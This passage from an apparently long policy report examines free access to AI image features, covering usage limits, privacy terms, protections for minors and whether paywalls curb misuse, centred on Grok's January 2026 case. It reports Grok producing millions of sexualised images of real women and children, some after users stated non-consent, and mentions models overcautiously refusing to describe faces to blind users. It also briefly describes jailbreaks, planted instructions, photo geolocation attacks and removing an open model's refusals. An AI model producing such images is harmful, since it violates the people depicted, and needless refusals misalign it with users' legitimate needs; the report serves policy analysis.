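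Gemini's limits are harder to interpret. Since 17 May 2026, Google has measured usage by the computing power each request takes, which depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat. A question about a photo may therefore use more of the allowance at the end of a long conversation than at the start of a new one. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. People without a plan get "standard limits", for which Google publishes no figure. Subscribers get 2, 4, 20 or 80 times the standard amount, depending on the plan, so they can't work out their exact allowance either. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* mentions a further rolling limit on uploads but doesn't give a number.

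Claude's free limit resets every five hours, and the number of messages varies with demand, according to Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*. Anthropic can also impose other limits. Engadget's *Claude AI* gives limits of 20 files per chat and 500 MB per file, but a user could run out of messages long before reaching them.

Free users of ChatGPT and Gemini also get less capable models. Free ChatGPT users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, though they can ask it to think for longer. Luna scored slightly lower than Sol on self-harm in OpenAI's August image test. Gemini's free plan comes with the Flash-Lite model, and plans with the Gemini 4 models start at $4.99 a month, according to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

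Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free users get limited access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For people who use it, a planted instruction could do worse than distort a summary.

Signing in matters for safety because it lets the provider review a user's history and suspend their account. Gemini requires an account for uploads. ChatGPT's mobile website lets people attach a photo before signing in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*. OpenAI can still screen the photo and the answer, but it has less information about the person if they return.

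OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China or Russia, and Google lists neither among the countries where it sells Gemini plans. An older Google help page listed the free Gemini web app as available in more than 230 countries and territories, while Google's current paid plans cover more than 150 or 160. If the older figure still holds, people in dozens of places can use only the free version of Gemini.

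Other large services also offer, or have offered, free image input. Meta AI began answering questions about photos in September 2024, and xAI opened Grok to non-paying users of X that December. In China, Alibaba's Qwen Chat was accepting images for free by early 2025. These services' limits may have changed since launch, because providers revise them often. OpenAI and Google both rewrote theirs within four months of each other in 2026.

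### What users may do with images

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to everyone who uses its services, with no separate rules for free and paid users. Most of the rules relevant to photos are not specifically about images, so the last column gives an example of an image request that each rule would probably cover.

| Subject | What OpenAI bans | Example |
|---|---|---|
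| Identifying people | Face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them | Building a searchable set of faces from holiday photos on social media |
| Surveillance | Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces | Naming passers-by from a street camera |
| Sensitive traits | Classifying people by personal traits or biometric data, including inferring sensitive attributes | Sorting job applicants' photos by apparent religion |
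| Emotions | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Rating how bored each pupil looks |
| Likeness | Using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Placing a colleague at a riot in a realistic fake photo |
| Sexual images | Non-consensual intimate content | Removing the clothes from a photo of a former partner |
| Minors | Any sexualisation of people under 18, whether or not AI made the material | Asking for a description of an abuse image |
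| Deception | Fraud, scams and impersonation | Altering a receipt for an insurance claim |

Several of these rules closely follow the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, including those on emotion recognition in workplaces and on predicting crime from someone's traits alone. As a result, they are more precise about what an employer or a police force might do than about what an individual with a phone might do. OpenAI's list doesn't mention naming a stranger in a photo or working out where someone's house is. Both would have to fall under a general ban on compromising other people's privacy, which covers monitoring and profiling people without their authorisation. A stalker's request clearly breaks that rule, but it is less clear whether someone breaks it by asking for the name of a street musician they photographed.

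The emotion rule also depends on the setting. A manager may not upload a picture of a meeting and ask who looks unhappy, but a user who asks whether her sister looks upset in a wedding photo doesn't break that rule. The distinction is sensible because the manager has power over the people in the picture and could use a bad guess against them.

OpenAI also bans circumventing its safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing". A visual jailbreak therefore breaks the rules even if the answer is harmless. Read literally, the ban would also cover an independent researcher who tried one on ChatGPT without an invitation. However, the same policies permit research, evaluation and benchmarking within certain limits. It would be better if OpenAI said plainly that it allows good-faith testing, since outsiders have produced much of the evidence about image safety.

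A subscription doesn't grant exceptions to the rules, but OpenAI can let specific partners do things it otherwise forbids after reviewing the proposed use and its safeguards. Police and intelligence agencies need OpenAI's approval.

Google sets broader permission rules in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), where it tells users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to use, and to get permission before using people's faces in Gemini. Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary uploads, such as a screenshot of someone else's post or a street scene with strangers in it. Because nearly everyone breaks these rules, they do little to guide honest users, but they do give Google grounds to act when someone uploads images in bad faith.

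### What happens to an uploaded photo

A provider can use an uploaded photo to train later models, show it to human reviewers or just store it. On ChatGPT, the terms differ mainly between individuals and businesses. OpenAI may use images and files from its services for individuals, including paid personal plans, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Engadget reports that the setting that allows this, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for free accounts. Users can turn it off under Data Controls in the settings.

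Google's equivalent setting, Keep Activity, is normally on by default for adults. While it is on, Google saves uploaded photos, including those shared from Google Photos, and may use them to train its models with the help of human reviewers. But it does not use video or shared screens from Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, to improve its services unless the user agrees.

The next table shows how long OpenAI and Google keep material from personal accounts. The periods for OpenAI come from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026.

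| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to three years if a reviewer has seen it |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| Training on temporary chats | No | No |

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't necessarily delete the photos uploaded to it. OpenAI can save uploads separately in a Library so that users can reuse them, and the saved copy remains after the chat is deleted. To remove a photo completely, a user may have to delete the conversation, delete the file from the Library and then empty the Library's trash.

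OpenAI also keeps deleted chats for longer when security or the law requires it. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of The New York Times's copyright case against the company. OpenAI told users that the order did not change their control over whether their chats were used for training.

Google may keep Gemini chats that human reviewers have seen, even after the user deletes them. If someone uploads a photo of a rash in January 2027 with Keep Activity on, a reviewer looks at it in February, and the user deletes the chat in March, Google may keep the reviewed copy until early 2030. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects users well when the chat is a question about cooking, but much less when it contains a picture of their face or a letter with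 their address on it, because the photo itself can identify them.

Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting shortens storage to 72 hours and stops Google from training on future chats, but people may still review chats for safety. If a user with the setting off sends feedback about a bad answer, Google collects up to 24 hours of chats, including any uploads, and can keep them for up to three years. Google may therefore keep a private photo for longer because the user complained about how Gemini described it.

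Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may look at users' content to investigate abuse, answer support requests, deal with legal matters or improve the models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason.

Anthropic (2026) states that the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes user data from feedback and bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted it to use. When the company introduced this choice in 2025, it set the retention period at up to five years for users who agreed and 30 days for those who did not.

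None of these settings belongs to the other people in a picture, who probably don't know that the upload happened.

### Adverts and business accounts

Advertising is one of the few terms that depend on what a user pays. OpenAI shows adverts in some countries to users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) counts uploaded images as personal data and allows the company to use personal data to personalise adverts for these users, subject to their settings. The policy would therefore allow OpenAI to use a photo of a worn-out sofa to advertise a new one, though this doesn't show that it does so. The company says it does not share conversations with advertisers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show adverts and would tell users if that changed.

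Business customers get stronger protection against having their data used for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, although an organisation can choose to share its data. Google makes a similar promise for Gemini Enterprise. But a business account also gives the employer more control. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to see an employee's content, and in some workspaces the organisation's policy determines how long saved files are kept. An employee who wants advice about a photo of a medical letter may care more about keeping it from their employer than about keeping it out of OpenAI's training data, in which case a personal account with training turned off could be the better choice.

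### Users under 18

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT and requires teenagers to have permission from a parent or guardian. It estimates users' ages as well as using the date of birth they enter, and applies stricter rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. For example, an adult who uploads a mirror photo might get advice on losing weight, while a 14-year-old who sends the same picture should get a more careful answer that doesn't criticise their body or suggest an extreme diet.

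OpenAI built these rules into the later stages of GPT-6 Astra's training. They cover sexual content, eating disorders and body image, self-harm, graphic violence, emotional reliance on the model, and dangerous activities or age-restricted goods. The model should also decline romantic roleplay with teenagers and encourage those who seem to be struggling to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor. Outside the model, ChatGPT limits some sensitive content, suggests breaks during long sessions and lets parents link their account to their child's. A linked parent can manage some settings and receives an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern, but either side can end the link at any time.

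OpenAI tested Astra on difficult cases drawn from real use, some of them adversarial. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, by the widest margins on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The other four were sexual content, emotional reliance, gore and self-harm. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the results don't show how often teenagers get a bad answer in everyday use.

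These results are encouraging, but they describe a model that most free users don't get. A teenager on the free plan talks to GPT-5.6 Luna, which was not part of the comparison. OpenAI also ran the tests with its protections for under-18s switched on, so they don't measure what happens when a 15-year-old is wrongly classified as an adult. OpenAI's description of the tests doesn't mention images. A test with photos would be valuable because a picture of someone's body or of a bottle of pills can reveal a problem that the typed question leaves out.

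OpenAI may find it harder to estimate someone's age when they attach a photo before signing in, because it has no account history to use. It could treat every signed-out visitor as a possible teenager. This would be the safest choice and a small inconvenience to adults, who could sign in.

Google's minimum age for Gemini is 13, or the local equivalent, for personal and school accounts, and 18 for work accounts. Its rules for younger children are confusing, so parents would have to check the settings. On one help page, Google tells parents they can turn off Gemini for under-13s in Family Link, its system for supervising children's accounts, but also says that supervised accounts can't use the Gemini web app.

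Google limits its paid AI plans to adults, according to its current plan page, so a 16-year-old who uses Gemini with a personal account is generally on the free version, which uses the smaller model. If smaller models are worse at noticing danger in a photo, young people would be among those most affected, and providers should test their free models for teenage users at least as carefully as their flagship models.

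Anthropic has long required Claude's users to be 18 or over. This rule avoids the need to design a version for teenagers, but it protects teenagers only as far as Anthropic can detect and remove those who sign up anyway.

### Free access for developers

Free access for developers differs from a free chat account. Developers send requests from their own software and may pass on photos from their own users. Google AI Studio lets them use some Gemini models for free, and Google lists "content used to improve our products" among the terms of this free version. Chat users can turn off the Keep Activity setting, whereas Google's plan page directs developers who want more to a paid plan. Google also requires developers to be at least 18 and in a supported region.

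OpenAI, by contrast, charges developers for access to its models but does not train on their content by default. A photo sent through a developer's app can therefore have more protection from training than one uploaded to a free ChatGPT account with the default settings.

Not all protections for teenagers carry over to developers' products. ChatGPT's parental controls work only in ChatGPT, so a company that builds a homework app on the same model has to provide its own. OpenAI forbids business customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent. In March 2026, it also released safety policies that developers can put in their prompts, covering graphic violence, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, roleplay and age-restricted goods. OpenAI calls them a starting point and not a guarantee of safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases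 Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

Users of a third-party app may not know whose model processes their photos or whether the developer pays for it. If a small plant-identification app runs on the free version of Google AI Studio, the terms let Google use the photos to improve its products. A user who has turned off Keep Activity in Gemini has no equivalent setting in the app.

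## Whether limiting free access reduces misuse

The argument that providers can easily reduce misuse by charging for image features, or by restricting what free accounts can do with them, has three premises. The first is that many people who misuse a model would not pay for it or give their name. The second is that those who do pay leave a record that the provider or the police can use to trace them. The third is that people who lose free access can't find another free tool that works equally well.

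The premises can be combined in a formula. Let $s$ be the share of misuse that comes from people who already pay or would start paying. Let $r$ be the share of the remaining misuse that would move to a free substitute, and $d$ the share of paying users' misuse that the risk of getting caught deters. A paywall then prevents this share of all misuse:

$$M = (1-s)(1-r) + s\,d$$

Suppose that for casual misuse $s$ is 20%, $r$ is 50% and $d$ is 10%, so the paywall prevents 42% of that misuse. For determined people, $s$ might be 60% and $r$ 90%, with $d$ unchanged, and the paywall would prevent only 10%. These values are invented, but they show why a paywall could reduce total misuse and still do little to stop the most dangerous users.

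The best real-world evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. This evidence is about image editing, in which a model alters a picture, rather than image understanding, in which a model answers questions about one.

### Grok and the January 2026 paywall

Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owned. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask the account to change it, and the account posted the result publicly. The feature was free on X with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

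In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

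AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European campaign organisation, notes that simple requests worked without a jailbreak. Of the 20,000 images it sampled from the last week of December, 53% showed people in minimal attire, mostly women.

Overnight on 8–9 January, X stopped non-paying users from making image requests to the Grok account. But CNN (2026) reported that any user could still alter a picture with Grok through an "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's own website and app still generated images for free.

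Critics objected to the principle of the restriction as well as its gaps. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Nolan (2026) reports that the British prime minister's spokesperson said the change simply turned a feature for making unlawful images into a premium service. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had turned into explicit images, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified subscribers. Data from AI Forensics suggest that verified users made 22% of the Grok account's images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

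Governments acted before it was clear whether the paywall worked. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X. Two days later, X announced limits that also applied to subscribers. The Grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing, and X would block all users from generating such images with Grok wherever they are illegal, according to TechSpot (2026).

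These limits were only partly effective. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok continued to sexualise people even when users explicitly said those people had not consented.

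The website and app took longer to change reliably. Ofcom said in October 2026 that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January. But AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January, so the block either came later that month or did not fully work. SpaceXAI has since stopped people in the UK from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images through the service. It made these changes after talks with Ofcom, which could not investigate the creation of illegal images there because Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots.

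Ofcom has finished gathering evidence on X itself but has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle adds that none of the three annual risk assessments X had published under EU law assessed Grok.

### Whether abuse fell

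Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the paywall. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics.

A rough calculation shows how much each change could have contributed. If subscribers kept making as many images as before and nobody else subscribed, the total would fall to 22% of its earlier level. If the share showing minimal attire also fell from 50% to 10%, the number of such images would fall to 4.4% of its earlier level. The paywall would have reduced the number by a factor of about 4.5, and the fall in the share, whatever caused it, would have reduced it by a further factor of five.

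AI Forensics attributes the lower share to new safeguards on X. That is plausible, but X made both changes within a week, and worldwide publicity may also have made subscribers more careful. The figures cover only what the Grok account posted in public. Anyone who moved to the free website left no public trace, so the evidence shows only that public abuse on X fell.

Free access alone can't explain the surge, because the feature was already free in the nine days before Musk's post, when the account posted a fourteenth as many images. Users were copying one another in public, and the paywall may have worked partly by interrupting that. A provider can't expect a paywall to have the same effect on misuse by people acting alone and for their own reasons.

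### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU bans some AI tools whether or not users pay for them. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. Nobody may market such systems, put them into service or use them in the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever limit applies.

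The EU ban covers both apps built to undress people in images and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explained this scope when lawmakers reached a provisional deal in May. A general image editor can therefore break the rule. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A subscription fee alone would probably not count, because it does not stop a subscriber from making the image.

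Enforcement has barely started. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to be gone was subject to Estonian law, which suggests that authorities may find it much harder to reach sites run from outside the EU. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. It is also taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet know for certain which safeguards are enough.

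### What carries over to image understanding

The EU ban covers creating pictures, so it does not stop a chat model from working out where the person in a photo lives. Three lessons from Grok probably apply to image understanding too: restricting one route achieves little while other routes to the same ability stay free, some misusers already pay, and safeguards that exempt subscribers do not affect them.

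The main difference is that Grok posted its pictures in public, where victims could report them and researchers could count them. When a chat model gives someone a street address, only that user and the provider know. A provider that put image questions behind a paywall could measure the effect from its own records, but outsiders would have almost no data to compare.

The motives also differ. Many Grok users were joining in a public joke that mocked a woman, and having to pay probably put some of them off. Someone searching for a former partner's new home has a stronger reason to pay, and needs to succeed only once.

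### What misusers would have to pay

Location requests are a good test of whether price deters misuse because the cost of an attack is known. Shi and colleagues calculated that theirs cost 17.3 cents a photo with Gemini 3 Flash and 11.7 cents with GPT-5-mini. Gemini succeeded more often, so each photo located to within 1 km cost about the same with either model, at 67 cents with Gemini and 69 cents with GPT-5-mini. A stalker would not know which answers were correct, but could easily afford to try several photos of the same house.

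X's subscription cost about $8 a month when Grok's paywall began. For the same money, someone could try 46 photos with Gemini or 68 with GPT-5-mini. That price is too low to stop a person with a particular victim in mind. Price matters more for mass misuse, since searching 100,000 photos would cost between $11,700 and $17,300.

That protection weakens as models get cheaper. Even if prices only halved each year, the cheaper search would fall to about 1.5 cents a photo after three years, and 100,000 photos would cost less than $1,500. A provider could slow this for its own app by keeping its subscription price constant, but not for competitors that charge per request.

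People also pay for tools whose whole purpose is abuse. PrimeTel's *Big Tech under fire as regulators demand total wipeout* describes a legal case against apps that require users to buy credits before they can remove someone's clothes from a photo. Prosecutors say that Apple and Google take 15% to 30% of each payment. The first premise is therefore true of some misusers and false of others. The trouble of entering card details probably deters people more than the price does, so a paywall works best against impulsive misuse.

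### Whether payment identifies people

Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s X limits Grok AI image editing to paid users* notes that X subscribers have to register a name and payment details. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* argues that the paywall made harm something people could buy, but that it also offers a way to track offenders. It suggests that platforms flag users in places with laws against non-consensual intimate images and, where appropriate, report them to the authorities.

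Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, is sceptical. He told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying an offender helps only after the harm is done. St. Clair said this approach leaves victims to report the abuse and police to track down the offenders.

These objections are stronger for image understanding. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself can report it, but she will probably never learn that a stranger asked a chatbot where her photo was taken. Payment details help only if the provider notices the request, or if the police already have a suspect and ask for records. Someone who plans a crime carefully may avoid being identified either way by using a prepaid card.

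Providers can make users traceable without charging them. They can require users to sign in before uploading a photo, as Google does with Gemini, and could also ask for a confirmed phone number. This would deter some of the same people as requiring payment, though it would still exclude people who have no phone of their own or need to stay anonymous.

### Free substitutes and open-weight models

A paywall at ChatGPT would mainly send misusers to other companies' free chatbots, such as Gemini or Claude. Even if all the providers agreed to charge, misusers could still use open-weight models.

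In Anthropic's test on Flickr photos, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did almost as well as Claude Opus 5. The same abilities can protect people. Shi and colleagues also used an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to plan GeoShift's false clues. Someone running that model at home could plan those edits without sending the original photo to a company.

The developer of a downloaded model can't suspend its users, because they don't need an account and the developer never sees their requests. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have. A skilled user can weaken the model's trained refusals, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did by silencing a tiny share of a model's neurons.

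Licences add little protection. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows almost any use and mainly requires people who pass the model on to keep certain notices. Google's terms for Gemma 3 are stricter and prohibit a list of harmful uses, including illegal activity. But a developer can enforce such terms only if it learns of the violation and can find the person responsible, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone already willing to commit a crime.

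Hardware is a more practical obstacle to running open models on one's own computer. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 4 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so it fits on many gaming computers. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes even with the same compression. Most people who want to use the largest open models therefore have to rent servers or go through a hosting company, which can check who they are and close their accounts.

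Substitutes for free chat models have existed for years in image editing. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudified images on the forum 4chan, connects the growing threat to image generators such as Stable Diffusion and video generators such as Wan, both of which people can download.

But people won't necessarily use a substitute just because it exists. While Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised or nudifying images an hour, the five other leading deepfake sites averaged 79, according to an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Nolan cites. This is the best evidence for restricting access, because those sites were available throughout and Grok's convenience still seems to have created a great deal of new abuse. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since such sites can also produce images that users never post. The ten nudification sites in the later count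 had 38 million visits in a month, or about 51,000 an hour.

The third premise is therefore false for misusers who are technically skilled or determined, and partly true for those who would only use the most convenient free tool.

### What free access is worth

A paywall also affects people who use the feature honestly. A blind person may need a model to read a letter, check which tin is soup or find out what a relative has posted. Sighted people do all of this for free, so charging for image input adds to the cost of a disability. Students also benefit from free access, particularly when a question contains a diagram or handwritten equation that would be tedious to type.

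The same fee is a much greater burden in a poorer country. An $8 monthly subscription takes 4% of a monthly income of $200 and 0.2% of one of $4,000. Many people also have no card that a foreign company accepts. A regional price would make the subscription more affordable but would not help people without an accepted card to pay for it.

Free access also lets more people examine the models. AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate could measure Grok's output because its account posted it publicly, and ordinary users had noticed the problem before either group published a count. This argument is weaker than the one about accessibility, since a university or newspaper can afford a subscription. But when free users can try only a weaker model, it is harder for the public to judge what the provider's best model can do.

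Even a fairly effective paywall excludes a very large number of honest people for each misuser it stops. Suppose that a service has 100 million free users, that one in 10,000 misuses the image feature, and that a paywall stops 42% of the 10,000 misusers. If 95% of the honest users don't subscribe, the paywall stops 4,200 misusers and excludes almost 95 million honest people, or about 22,600 for each misuser stopped. This could be worthwhile if each misuser might otherwise cause a catastrophe, but people capable of that are the most likely to pay or find a substitute.

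### Other ways to limit access

Providers have other options, and most of them exclude fewer honest users.

| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall | Deters impulsive misuse | Excludes people who can't pay |
| Age check | Protects children from unsuitable content | Does nothing about adult misusers |
| Identity check | Makes misuse easier to trace | Creates a store of sensitive documents |
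| Rate limit | Slows down mass misuse | One photo may be enough |
| Vetted access | Lets specialists do risky work | Favours people at known institutions |
| Same safeguards for everyone | Covers paying misusers too | Some harmful answers still get through |

A reliable age check would help a provider give teenagers more careful answers about their bodies, but an adult stalker would pass it. Age checks can also fail. During its investigation, Ofcom found that X sometimes showed pornography to users who had not proved they were 18, although X had meant to restrict it. X has since changed its service.

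An identity check, such as uploading a passport, gives stronger evidence of who a user is than a payment card does, and it is free for the user. But it is too much to require for everyday tasks, such as getting help with a gas bill. A leak would expose users' identity documents along with their photos, and some users have good reasons to hide their names, including people who are hiding from someone. Identity checks make more sense for a few abilities that could cause serious harm.

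Rate limits take little effort to add, and most users rarely notice them if the provider sets them high enough. They did not prevent the Grok scandal, because the free feature already had daily limits and millions of people could each make a few images. They are more useful against someone who searches thousands of photos or keeps retrying a jailbreak. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a user with three uploads a day has a 27% chance of at least one success on the first day and a 96% chance after ten days. The limit gives the provider time to notice the attempts, but this helps only if the provider monitors for them.

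Under vetted access, a provider blocks a risky use by default and allows it for people who can show a legitimate need, such as a virologist with a failed experiment or a journalist verifying a photo from a war. Vetting separates honest users from dangerous ones better than a paywall does, because the provider checks their purpose rather than their ability to pay. But it takes time and staff, and a freelance journalist in a small country may struggle to prove who she is. Anthropic passes restricted biology questions to another model, which makes such delays easier to bear because unvetted users may still get a useful answer.

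Safeguards that apply to every account should come first, because they are the only measure in the table that acts on the harmful answer itself. They still need careful adjustment, since some models have refused to describe faces to blind users. If the safeguards are failing badly, a provider can switch off the affected ability for everyone while it repairs them. On the first day of the surge, xAI could have stopped Grok from editing photos of real people. Subscribers would have lost the feature for a few weeks, but the people in the photos would have been protected from misuse by subscribers as well as by free users.
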